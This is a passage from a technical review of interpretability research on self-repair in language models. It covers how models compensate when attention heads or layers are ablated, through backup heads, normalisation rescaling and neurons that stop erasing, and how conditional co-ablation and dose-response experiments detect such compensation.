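When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs erasing less. The most regular compensation in the study was therefore mostly reduced cleanup, rather than attention layers taking over for each other. Later attention layers accounted for much more of the response when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

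Some of the attention layers' response could also come from heads suppressing the answer less, because one layer can contain both heads that copy the answer and heads that suppress it, as layer 10 of GPT-2 small does. McGrath and colleagues did not look at individual heads, so they could not distinguish this weaker suppression from backup.

### Does dropout cause backups?

Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 small has backup heads because its training used dropout. The Chinchilla model's training used no form of dropout, including variants that skip whole layers, yet the model still compensated. McGrath and colleagues conclude that this disproves the conjecture.

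The Chinchilla result shows that compensation can develop without dropout, but dropout may still have made backup heads more common or stronger in GPT-2 small. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and the Chinchilla study removed whole layers while the GPT-2 small study removed three heads. Only the attention layers' part of the Chinchilla result bears directly on backup heads, since MLPs that erase less are not backups.

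There is also no sign that erasure depends on dropout, since Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction between adjacent layers was missing from the two model families that use dropout. A better test would be to train the same model with and without dropout and then remove the same kind of heads from both, but none of these studies did this.

If dropout isn't the cause, it is unclear why a model would learn to compensate. A model in normal use never loses a layer, so parameters that prepare it for that seem wasted. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor models that can work without it. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. They also mention superposition, the storage of many features in overlapping directions, as a possible explanation.

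### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that removing single heads would give cleaner results. They used text from The Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models were trained. They used a million tokens each for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and the Pythia models, and fewer for models such as Llama-7B.

They removed one head at a time by resample ablation, replacing its output with the output it produced on unrelated text. They measured the change in the logit of the token that came next in the original text, whether or not the model had ranked it first.

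The paper's main plot for Pythia-1B shows each head as a point, with its average direct effect on the horizontal axis and the average change in the right token's logit when the head's output is replaced on the vertical axis. The replacement output comes from unrelated text, so it should contribute almost nothing to that logit. If nothing else in the model responds, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 should lower the logit by 0.5, which puts the head on the line *y* = −*x*.

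For a head with a positive direct effect, the position of its point has a simple meaning:

- Between the diagonal and the horizontal axis, the model has repaired part of the loss.
- On the horizontal axis, the model has repaired all of it.
- Above the axis, the right token scores higher without the head.
- Below the diagonal, removing the head has also made later components do worse.

Many of Pythia-1B's heads were between the diagonal and the axis. Some of them were in the last layer, where even the MLP could not respond to their removal, because Pythia-1B runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel. Something other than a head or a neuron must therefore produce part of the repair.

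### Why they kept only 2% of the tokens

A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens. A head that copies names, for instance, contributes little when the next word is not a name, so an average over all tokens would mostly measure noise. For each head, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, or 20,000 out of a million.

On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average. This held across model sizes and families, although the amount varied widely between heads.

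This selection makes the measurement clearer but less representative. It picks out cases where a head strongly supports the correct token, and other components probably support that token too. Self-repair may be unusually large in these cases, so the averages do not describe a typical token.

### Partial, noisy and sometimes excessive repair

On average the repair was partial, so removing a head still lowered the correct token's logit. There were also large differences between tokens, which the averages don't show. Rushing and Nanda illustrated these differences with four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M, using 5,000 tokens for each.

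On average, the model seemed to make up for removing two of the heads, L22H11 and L20H6, but the amount it recovered varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it recovered far less than the head had contributed, and on others it recovered more, so removing the head improved the prediction.

For the other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the change in that token's logit. A head with little direct effect would be expected to show this, but L20H14 had a significant direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may compensate almost completely for the loss of this head.

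They conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation or follow a simple rule. Their example is a rule that the model repairs 70% of every late head's direct effect, which their data clearly contradict. The similar figure from McGrath and colleagues is an average for the middle layers of one model on factual prompts, so it should not be used to correct the measured effect of a particular head.

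### Repair through normalisation

The repair in Pythia-1B's last layer comes from the final normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor *S*, which is proportional to the stream's length. If removing a head shortens the stream, *S* falls to *S*′, and all the other contributions grow.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head in the last layer, where nothing else can respond:

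change in the logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect.

The first term is the boost to the token's original logit. The second is the loss of the head's contribution, which the model also rescales. Subtracting the change in the head's direct effect gives the self-repair:

self-repair = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × (original logit + change in the head's direct effect).

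Suppose the right token has a logit of 10 and the ablation reduces *S* from 51 to 50, so that *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The table shows the result for three heads with different direct effects. For simplicity, we assume the scaling factor falls by the same amount in each case and the ablated head contributes nothing.

| Head's direct effect | Change in the logit | Self-repair | Self-repair as a share of the direct effect |
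|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −1.84 | 0.16 | 8% |
| 0.5 | −0.31 | 0.19 | 38% |
| 0.1 | +0.10 | 0.20 | 198% |

The model regains a little under 0.2 logits in each case. This is small compared with what the first head contributed, but about twice what the third head contributed. Removing the third head therefore raises the correct token's logit, so a repair larger than the loss does not have to come from a backup head.

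Removing a head shortens the stream much only if the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. For example, if the stream has length 51 and the head's output has length 1, removing an output that points the same way leaves a length of 50. Removing one at right angles to the rest of the stream leaves about 50.99, so the rescaling is negligible. Rushing and Nanda suggest that outputs often align because many components support the same token. If so, the effect should be especially strong on the 2% of tokens they selected.

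They measured the scaling factor for L11H2, a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The factor fell in 90.66% of cases on the selected tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The vector that resample ablation inserts can partly restore the length. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. They therefore advise against zero ablation and suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during ablations.

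### What the 30% figure means

Ablating a head in an earlier layer can also change the outputs of later components. Rushing and Nanda split the self-repair into changes in later heads, changes in later MLPs and a remainder, which they attribute to normalisation. This remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect in many layers.

Elsewhere in the paper they describe this figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if a head's direct effect is 1.0, total self-repair is 0.6, and normalisation supplies 0.3, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

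The average also depends on how Rushing and Nanda treated extreme values. Where the direct effect is small, the percentage can be enormous, as in the last row of the table. They therefore counted any token above 100% as 100% and any token below zero as zero. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation restores about 30% on every token, or that it restores everything on three tokens out of ten and nothing on the rest. They say the figure is evidence that the effect exists but not a precise measure of its size.

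Studies that use the logit difference should find a smaller effect, because rescaling also raises the logits of competing tokens. In the example, a rescaling of 1.02 adds 0.20 to the right token's logit and 0.16 to that of a wrong token with a logit of 8, so the gap between them grows by only 0.04. The choice of measure may partly explain why Ahmad and colleagues, who used a difference between answers, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, while Gong and colleagues found that freezing normalisation made GPT-2 small's backup heads easier to detect.

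Normalisation also affects direct logit attribution, which holds the scaling factor fixed. To measure how much this matters in GPT-2 small, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, subtracted each attention head's output from the final residual stream and let the scaling factor adjust. On average, the attribution score differed from the resulting change in the logit by 49% of that change's size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

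They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with constant scaling factors. This brought the error to zero because the scaling no longer depends on the residual stream. On most text, these models predict the next token almost as well as the originals. Repeating the self-repair experiments on them would show how much compensation remains without rescaling.

### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda call their second mechanism anti-erasure. To study it, they looked more closely at the MLP erasure that McGrath and colleagues had found and asked which neurons in an MLP layer are responsible for it.

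They removed L10H11, an attention head just before the final MLP layer in Pythia-160M, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit had risen the most. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

The selection method favours this result to some extent, because a neuron that starts with a very negative contribution has more room to rise. But the selected neurons typically stayed negative and only moved closer to zero, as one would expect if they were erasing a signal that had weakened. If the changes were random, many of these neurons should have ended up well above zero.

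On most of these tokens, the MLP layer as a whole supported the right answer, even though some of its neurons opposed that answer. A measurement of whole layers, such as the one in the Chinchilla study, would miss these neurons.

Individual neurons could repair a large share of the lost effect. In Llama-7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda removed the head L30H8, the neuron that repaired the most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. They found a similar concentration in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

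The neurons responsible varied with the text. For L10H11, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. This suggests that different neurons erase different signals and that the model has no fixed group of repair neurons for this head.

Rushing and Nanda do not give an overall share for anti-erasure, because small changes to the experiment could change it considerably. In their experience, a few neurons could often account for most of an MLP layer's repair. But about 40% of the neurons in the final layer also changed slightly, some helping and some hurting, and many of these changes cancelled out. For example, if the ten strongest neurons add 0.5 logits and the others remove 0.2, the layer repairs 0.3, and the top ten account for 167% of that repair.

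Neurons also repair in ways other than anti-erasure. In three of the four models, the neurons that repaired the most usually opposed the correct token before the ablation. In Llama-7B, only the single strongest neuron did so on average, which suggests that the others repaired by adding support for the correct token. The study does not report the later attention heads' share of the repair separately, so it does not show how much comes from heads that could be backups.

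### The iterative inference hypothesis

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis to explain why models repair themselves. It holds that a transformer builds its prediction gradually, with each layer slightly correcting the current guess. Several heads may then be able to make the same correction. The first head to do so also leaves a signal in the residual stream that the correction is no longer needed. If a researcher removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head makes the correction instead.

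On this account, a backup head is an ordinary head that does the same job in other contexts, so a model can have backup heads without having learned specifically to compensate for damage.

In GPT-2 small, Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names. The information they need is therefore present before the name movers act, and something that happens between that point and the backup heads normally stops them from using it. However, the experiment bypasses every component in between, so it does not show that the name movers alone are responsible.

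Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of L21H1, a head in GPT-2 medium, back into the residual stream that the head reads, the head's direct effect fell. It fell further when they added three or five times the output. They call such heads self-repressing and suggest that the output may contain a signal that the task is done. The normalisation before the head could explain part of the fall more simply, because it shrinks everything else the head reads when a large vector is added to the stream. Other heads were self-reinforcing and contributed more when they received their own output.

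Some evidence goes against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda observe informally that models do not seem to repair the loss of heads that attend to the previous token, or of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Some circuits also depend on steps in a particular order. In the IOI task, for example, the S-inhibition heads have to act before the name movers can find the right name, and it is harder to see how a later layer could repeat that step.

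A similar pattern appears outside language models. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) found that transformers that make predictions from tables of data often recovered from skipping a middle or late layer, but generally not from skipping the first.

### What averages show about dedicated backup heads

The two surveys show that compensation also occurs in models other than GPT-2 small and on text other than sentences about Mary and John. Rushing and Nanda think compensation is less of a problem for finding circuits than it may seem, because the most important heads usually still stand out after partial repair. Less important heads are more likely to be misclassified.

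Neither survey shows that a model has dedicated backup heads. Suppose that removing a head with a direct effect of 1.0 leads to an average self-repair of 0.3. Any of the following would produce that average:

- Normalisation restores 0.3 on every token.
- One backup head restores the full 1.0 on 30% of tokens and does nothing on the rest.
- A different set of neurons stops erasing on each token, and together they restore an average of 0.3.

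Only the second case involves a dedicated backup head. Averaging over all the heads in a layer loses even more information, because a single head with a strong backup could raise the layer's average.

Low average compensation across prompts does not rule out backup heads. A head may do several jobs and have a backup for only one of them. If that job is rare, or if removing the head makes later components do worse at its other jobs, the average could be close to zero.

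Removing one head at a time could also miss backup heads that respond only when several heads are removed. If Wang and colleagues had removed only one of the three name movers, the other two would still have copied the right name, and the backup heads might have changed very little. Removing a whole layer avoids this problem only if all the heads that share the job are in that layer, and the three name movers are not all in one layer.

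Both surveys also measure repair only through direct effects on the output. Heads that mainly influence where other heads attend have little direct effect, so the results show little about whether such heads have backups.

Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally, but they say the repair through normalisation appears to be a side effect. They warn that other examples may be side effects too, because ablation can put a model into a state that no real text would produce.

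McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same heads replace a missing component across different contexts. To find out, researchers need to compare each later head's contribution before and after the same removal, over many kinds of text.

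## Comparing a head's importance before and after the main heads are removed

Removing a backup head from a working model does almost no harm, so the head is easy to miss with the usual tests. Gong and colleagues test every head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the heads that normally do the job, a method they call conditional co-ablation. A head that matters much more in the second test may be a backup.

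### Why testing one head at a time fails

Two heads form an OR gate if the model produces the right answer when either one is working. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model to compare the OR gate with two other arrangements, one of which is an adder. In each arrangement, two heads each add a number to a sum *x*, and a later component turns *x* into the output. Every head adds 1 except the adder's second head, which adds 1.5.

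| Arrangement | Output | Both heads working | One head removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND gate | max(0, *x* − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adder | *x* | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Removing either head of the OR gate alone doesn't change the output, so testing one head at a time gives both a score of zero, even though the output depends entirely on the pair.

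Automated methods for finding circuits have the same problem when either of two connections is enough on its own. A greedy search removes whichever connection it tests first, because removing it changes nothing, and then keeps the other, which has become essential. Methods that estimate every connection's effect from gradients in the intact model find neither. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reported that none of its three methods found both inputs to an OR gate.

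One remedy is to reverse the test by starting from a corrupted prompt, on which the model fails, and restoring one head's output from the original prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring either input of an OR gate brings the output back, so this test finds both. It misses the inputs of an AND gate, because restoring only one has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore run both tests. They assign a connection to an OR gate if only restoring reveals it, and to an AND gate if only removing reveals it.

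The OR gates found in GPT-2 small's circuit for the IOI task almost always joined heads with the same function. For example, several S-inhibition heads feed the same backup name mover. The three main name movers, however, affected the output like an adder.

Restoring works on an OR gate because both heads write a useful signal in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda give redundant backup heads as an example of an OR gate, but a backup head may write almost nothing while the main heads are working. Its output in the intact model then contains nothing useful to restore, so the reverse test misses it too. To find such a head, a researcher has to remove the main heads so that it responds.

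Interactions between components can be large. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found that, on two tasks, reversing and sorting sequences, removing a group of early components together did 14 times as much damage as their individual results predicted. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem with measuring components individually to the patching score, which partly measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of other components. In the IOI circuit, this hides some components and makes others look too important.

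### Measuring the growth in a head's effect

Conditional co-ablation starts with a set *S* of main heads, which the researcher must already know. For every other head *u*, Gong and colleagues calculate

growth(*u*) = size of *u*'s effect with *S* removed − size of *u*'s effect with *S* present.

The effect of a head is the change in the logits of all tokens when the researcher removes it. To turn this list of changes into one number, Gong and colleagues take its variance, weighting each token by the probability *pᵢ* that the intact model gives it. If the logit of token *i* changes by *vᵢ*, and *v̄* is the weighted average change, then

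size = Σ *pᵢ* (*vᵢ* − *v̄*)².

The measure is the size of the change in the logits, averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Changes to very unlikely tokens add little to the size. The measure does not use the right answer, so it also includes effects on other words.

As an example, suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%. It adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" as long as either the main heads or a backup head is working. If both stop working, the logit of "Mary" falls by 2 and that of "John" stays the same. The weighted average change is −1.8, and the size of the effect is

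0.9 × (−0.2)² + 0.1 × (1.8)² = 0.36.

The table compares the backup head with an irrelevant head and with a third head that adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" whatever the other heads do.

| Head | Effect with main heads present | Effect with main heads removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |

The backup head and the irrelevant head look the same in the intact model, which is the case Gong and colleagues' proof describes. If they tested heads only after removing the main ones, the independent head would rank as high as the backup, so they subtract the measurement from the intact model.

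With three main heads, a candidate's effect may depend on each one separately, on each pair, or on all three together. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect when the main heads are removed equals the sum of all these interactions, so they do not need to test every combination. For 141 candidates, their method takes 283 runs over the prompts. Testing each candidate with each main head separately would take 567 runs and would still miss any interaction among three or more heads.

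The growth score doesn't reflect the direction of an effect. A head that starts to oppose the right answer more strongly can score as high as one that starts to support it. A head that suppresses the right answer less once the main heads are removed usually scores below zero, because its effect shrinks. The ranking therefore tends to leave out such heads, although their weaker suppression accounts for part of self-repair.

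A head's effect can also grow without any change in what the head writes. In the worked example, the backup could write the same vector before and after the removal, and the vector would matter only once the main heads' signal was gone. A high score therefore shows that the model depends more on the head after the removal, but not that the head changed its output in response.

### Recovering the documented backups

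Gong and colleagues tested the method on the three name movers in GPT-2 small. They set the name movers' outputs to zero on 96 IOI prompts, ranked the other 141 heads by how much their importance grew, and checked the ranking against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had listed. They repeated this with four different samples of prompts.

The measure of success is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not on the list. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

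| State of the model | How the method scores each head | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Size of its effect | 0.603 |
| Intact | Best gradient-based estimate | 0.665 |
| Name movers removed | Size of its effect | 0.758 |
| Name movers removed | Gradient-based estimate | 0.767 |
| Both | Growth in its effect | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing a head's importance before and after the main heads are removed. Subtracting the head's score in the intact model from its score after the removal raised the best gradient-based method to 0.938, almost the same as the full method.

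The ranking identifies backup heads less reliably than its ROC-AUC of 0.941 suggests, because only 8 of the 141 heads are documented backups. The eight highest-ranked heads included four of them, and the top 20 included about six.

Growth's advantage is smaller with mean ablation than with the zero ablation used for the main result, but it is still large. With mean ablation, testing heads one at a time in the intact model gave 0.753, while growth gave 0.974.

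Some other measurements in the intact model identify backup heads nearly as well as growth does, or better. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracks the name movers' output size gave 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only a head's own activation, gradient and individual effect. A researcher who already knows what the backups should look like can therefore find many of them without removing any heads.

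These two measurements score higher because all eight backups are in the last three layers. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, the scores fell to 0.78 and 0.79, while growth still reached 0.91.

### Does any damage reveal the same heads?

If removing any three heads produced the same ranking, the method would only be finding heads that respond to damage in general. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Removing the S-inhibition heads, which also belong to the IOI circuit, gave 0.69.

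The method works better when the removed set omits some main heads than when it includes unrelated ones. Removing only one of the three name movers still gave a score of 0.94, although each backup's effect grew much less than when all three were removed. Small differences between heads can be enough to rank them. When Gong and colleagues removed unrelated heads along with the name movers, the score fell to 0.92 with one extra head and 0.74 with four.

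Rescaling by normalisation can also increase a head's effect even if the head itself does not respond to the removal. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling factors throughout the model at their values from the intact model, recovery rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the other heads' average growth fell below zero. Rescaling therefore accounts for some of the backups' growth, but it mostly made the other heads harder to tell apart from the backups.

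### Where the lost support comes from

Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads directly contributed to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues emphasise the backups, whose contribution roughly tripled, but the other heads made up for slightly more of the loss. On balance, those heads opposed the right name in the intact model. They include the two negative name movers, which suppress the right name less after the knockout. Gong and colleagues do not report how much of the 1.17 came from heads that stopped opposing the right name and how much came from heads that began to support it.

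The backup heads were already contributing in the intact model. Their combined 0.57 is more than a fifth of what the name movers contributed, but it comes to only about 0.07 per head, so each one is easy to miss.

L10H6 is a typical case. It directs 29% of its attention from the end of the prompt to the right name, much as a name mover does. Its direct contribution is 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed, while a randomly chosen comparison head contributes about 0.01. Removing the name movers therefore increases a contribution that L10H6 was already making. Ahmad and colleagues could not detect a response in L10H6, but they changed only two of the three name movers and measured the response differently.

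The backups became more important gradually. In the intact model, removing one of them lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.05. The drop rose to 0.06 after Gong and colleagues removed one name mover, 0.08 after two and 0.10 after all three. For random heads, the drop stayed at about 0.01 or 0.02.

Removing whole groups of heads showed the redundancy more clearly. The logit difference fell by 0.28 without the name movers, by 0.30 without the backups and by 1.30 without both. If the two groups worked independently, removing both would have lowered it by only 0.58. The groups therefore act as a partial OR gate, in which each makes up for much of the loss when the other is removed.

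### Freezing the heads that respond

A head may contribute more after an ablation without changing the final answer, because later components could cancel the increase. To test whether such increases affect the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze selected heads, replacing their outputs at the final token with those from the intact model. The frozen heads still contributed what they normally would, but their outputs could not change in response to the removal.

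Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. (Their direct contribution in the intact model is coincidentally also 0.57.) This is strong evidence that the backups' response supports the answer. The loss is only about half the 1.11 rise in their direct contribution, perhaps because other components partly compensate for the freezing too.

This loss must come from only six of the eight heads, since removing the name movers cannot change the outputs of L9H0 and L9H7.

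Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth caused a larger drop, 0.90, although only four of them were documented backups. The original list may therefore omit heads that contribute to the repair. Freezing eight random heads caused a drop of 0.27 on average, with large differences between samples, and freezing the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal caused a drop of only 0.03.

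A larger loss from freezing the heads a method selects does not mean that the method has found more backups. The best gradient-based method in the intact model selected eight heads, none of them documented backups, yet freezing those eight produced a loss of 1.36. Freezing the heads whose output size most closely tracked that of the name movers produced a loss of 1.97.

Freezing a head also doesn't show whether it is a backup head or a cleanup head. In the worked example at the start, the backup head adds nothing in the intact model and 1.5 after the writer head is removed, so freezing it lowers the total by 1.5. The cleanup head goes from −1.6 to 0, so freezing it keeps the −1.6 in place and lowers the total by 1.6. Freezing either head removes the apparent repair, but only the backup head was adding new support.

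### Do the selected heads play the same part?

Gong and colleagues next checked whether the top eight heads could complete a circuit that lacked its backups. They removed the name movers from both the incomplete circuit and the full model, then compared how much each lost. The gap was 0.47 logits. Adding the top eight heads to the circuit reduced it to 0.24. Adding the documented backups and the rest of the published circuit reduced it to 0.30, and with random heads added it was 0.50.

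This test has a weakness, because any heads that happen to produce a response of the right size will pass it. Heads selected by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect in the intact model, gave the smallest gap, 0.18, even though freezing them had almost no effect.

In a stricter test, Gong and colleagues checked whether removing the selected heads has the same effect as removing the documented backups. They removed the name movers in both cases. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart on average when they used the top eight heads by growth, and 1.24 apart when they used random heads. A gap of 0.99 is large for a model whose intact logit difference is only 2.57, though they describe it as a close match. The match was better across the whole vocabulary, where the KL divergence from the documented removal was 0.17 for the top eight heads and 0.47 for random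 heads.

### How independent are the labels?

Wang and colleagues chose the eight documented backup heads by their direct effects after the same knockout that this method uses. The method's results should therefore match their list to some extent, even if the list is wrong about what the heads do, so the list is not an independent standard for judging the method.

To check how much the similarity matters, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the change in their direct contribution, which is closer to the original measurement. This ranking recovered the list even better than ranking by growth did, with an ROC-AUC of 0.971. But its top eight heads repeatedly included L10H7, the main negative name mover, because the measure counts reduced opposition the same as new support.

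The attention ranking is a check that doesn't require removing any heads. The eight documented backups gave the right name an average of 19% of their attention from the end of the prompt, compared with 3% for other heads. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.09 with growth, so the two methods are not redundant. The attention evidence supports the claim that the backups as a group read the right name, but it cannot show that they respond when the name movers are removed. There are also exceptions within the group, such as L11H2, which attends mostly to the wrong name.

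Gong and colleagues identified five likely backups in the intact model, which addresses the problem more directly. Growth in importance recovered this list with an ROC-AUC of 0.983. Testing heads one at a time gave 0.44, but that comparison is not entirely fair, because Gong and colleagues deliberately favoured heads with weak effects when they made the list.

Better evidence comes from comparing the five heads with others in the same layers that had similarly small effects in the intact model. After the name movers were removed, the direct contribution of the five rose by 0.19, compared with 0.05 for the others. Freezing the five lowered performance by 0.51, compared with 0.13 for the others. Heads that look like spare name movers in the intact model therefore respond more than similar heads, and the original labels cannot have produced that result. This comparison covers only five heads,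 one task and one model.

### Other mechanisms in GPT-2 small

No list of documented backups exists for other parts of GPT-2 small, so Gong and colleagues used freezing to measure repair. They removed one of four groups of heads, froze each remaining head in turn, and recorded how much further performance fell. They ranked the heads by this further drop and compared the result with the ranking by growth, using different prompts for each ranking. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

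| Heads removed | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.030 |

The average correlation was 0.123, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.047 to 0.201. Gong and colleagues tested three kinds of prompt for each group, and the correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases. Growth is therefore usually only a very weak indicator of which heads do the repairing. For duplicate token heads, the two rankings were almost unrelated.

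Even for the name movers, the correlation is low compared with the ROC-AUC of 0.941. This may be partly because most heads hardly respond, so noise largely determines their order. ROC-AUC measures only how well the eight backups rank above the rest, so the order within each group doesn't affect it.

### Other models

Gong and colleagues also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, ranging from 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they removed four induction heads together with the ten remaining heads with the highest growth, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting repeated tokens.

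In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the induction heads and ten random heads. The ratio of the damage ranged from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22.5 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average ratio, with each model family weighted equally, was 6.7, or 3.55 without the Qwen model.

In a harder comparison, against the ten next-strongest induction heads in each model, removing the heads with the highest growth did more damage in only five of the eight models. The best gradient-based method, which uses only the intact model, had an average ratio of 6.9, slightly higher than growth's. This experiment therefore gives little reason to think that finding these heads requires a before-and-after comparison.

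Judging methods by damage also rewards any method that finds important heads, backups or not. Gong and colleagues had avoided relying on damage alone in GPT-2 small, because the heads that did the most damage to the IOI task were the poorest match for the documented backups. Rushing and Nanda had seen no sign that models repair the loss of induction heads, so these eight models may have had few induction-head backups to find.

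## Varying the signal's strength: do backups switch on or stop opposing?

Most experiments on backup heads compare a model with its main heads working to the same model with them removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these two states are too few to show whether a later head switches on only when the main heads fail or always responds in proportion to their signal. They varied the signal's strength in steps, and conclude that apparent self-repair comes from components that were already opposing the signal and oppose it less as it weakens.

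### What half strength reveals

In the earlier worked example, a writer head adds +2 to the right answer. Suppose a researcher halves its output instead of removing it. A cleanup head that always writes −0.8 times the signal now writes −0.8 instead of −1.6. A backup head with a threshold may still write nothing, because half the signal could be enough to keep it inactive.

| Later head | Writer at full strength | Writer at half strength | Writer removed |
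|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, in proportion | −1.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Backup, with a threshold | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Backup, in proportion | 0 | +0.75 | +1.5 |

A backup head could also respond in proportion to the change in the signal's strength, as in the last row. A proportional response is therefore evidence against a threshold, but it doesn't distinguish a cleanup head from a backup head.

### Placing ablations on one scale

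Ahmad and colleagues measure a signal's strength as a dose, λ, using pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it. A component has its normal activation at a dose of +1, its activation from the partner prompt at −1, and the midpoint of the two at 0.

Whatever value a researcher gives the component corresponds to some dose. If *a* is the normal activation, *m* the midpoint and *v* the new value, then

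λ = (*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *m*).

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint *m* is 2. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of (0 − 2)/(3 − 2) = −2 on the true statement, so the neuron signals "false" twice as strongly as it normally signals "true". On the false statement the dose is (0 − 2)/(1 − 2) = +2, which doubles the neuron's normal signal. Zero ablation removes the signal only if the midpoint is zero.

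Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the mean covers equal numbers of true and false statements. On a single pair, the dose can be far from 0, because the formula divides by a number that shrinks as the two activations get closer. With a mean of 2.2, the neuron above gets a dose of +0.2 on the true statement. If its two activations were 2.1 and 1.9, the same mean would give a dose of +2. In the study's data, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes up to 5.1.

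In resample ablation, the dose depends on the donor prompt. If the donors come from the same task and half of them are true, the dose is about equally likely to be +1, which changes almost nothing, or −1, which reverses the signal. Donors from unrelated text set the neuron to values typical of ordinary text, which vary a lot.

A later component's response would therefore vary from one donor to the next even if it always followed the same rule. Ahmad and colleagues think this variation accounts for some of what earlier studies recorded as noise. This follows from their formula, but they did not reanalyse those studies' data.

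### True and false statements in four models

The main experiment used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model read a statement and answered "True" or "False". The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. Ahmad and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens.

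In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement cut the margin by 53% to 57%, depending on the model.

They then chose later components to watch, using only the weights. Each was a single "direction", usually an MLP neuron but sometimes one part of an attention head's output, that strongly raises or lowers the scores of words related to truth. For example, one neuron in Llama lowers the scores of "lie", "lies" and "lying".

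The measurement nests one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to a chosen dose.
2. In this altered model, give the later direction the activation it has on the partner statement, where the core has the mirror-image dose.

The direction's contribution, E, is the amount by which the margin falls in the second step. E is positive if the direction was supporting the right verdict and negative if it was opposing it. E is a total effect, because the model recomputes everything after the direction.

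At a dose of 0, the core has the same activation on both statements, so a later direction can't use the core to tell them apart. Any contribution the later direction still makes must come from information that reached it by another route.

### Counterweights and relays

For most directions, the contribution changed with the dose along a nearly straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

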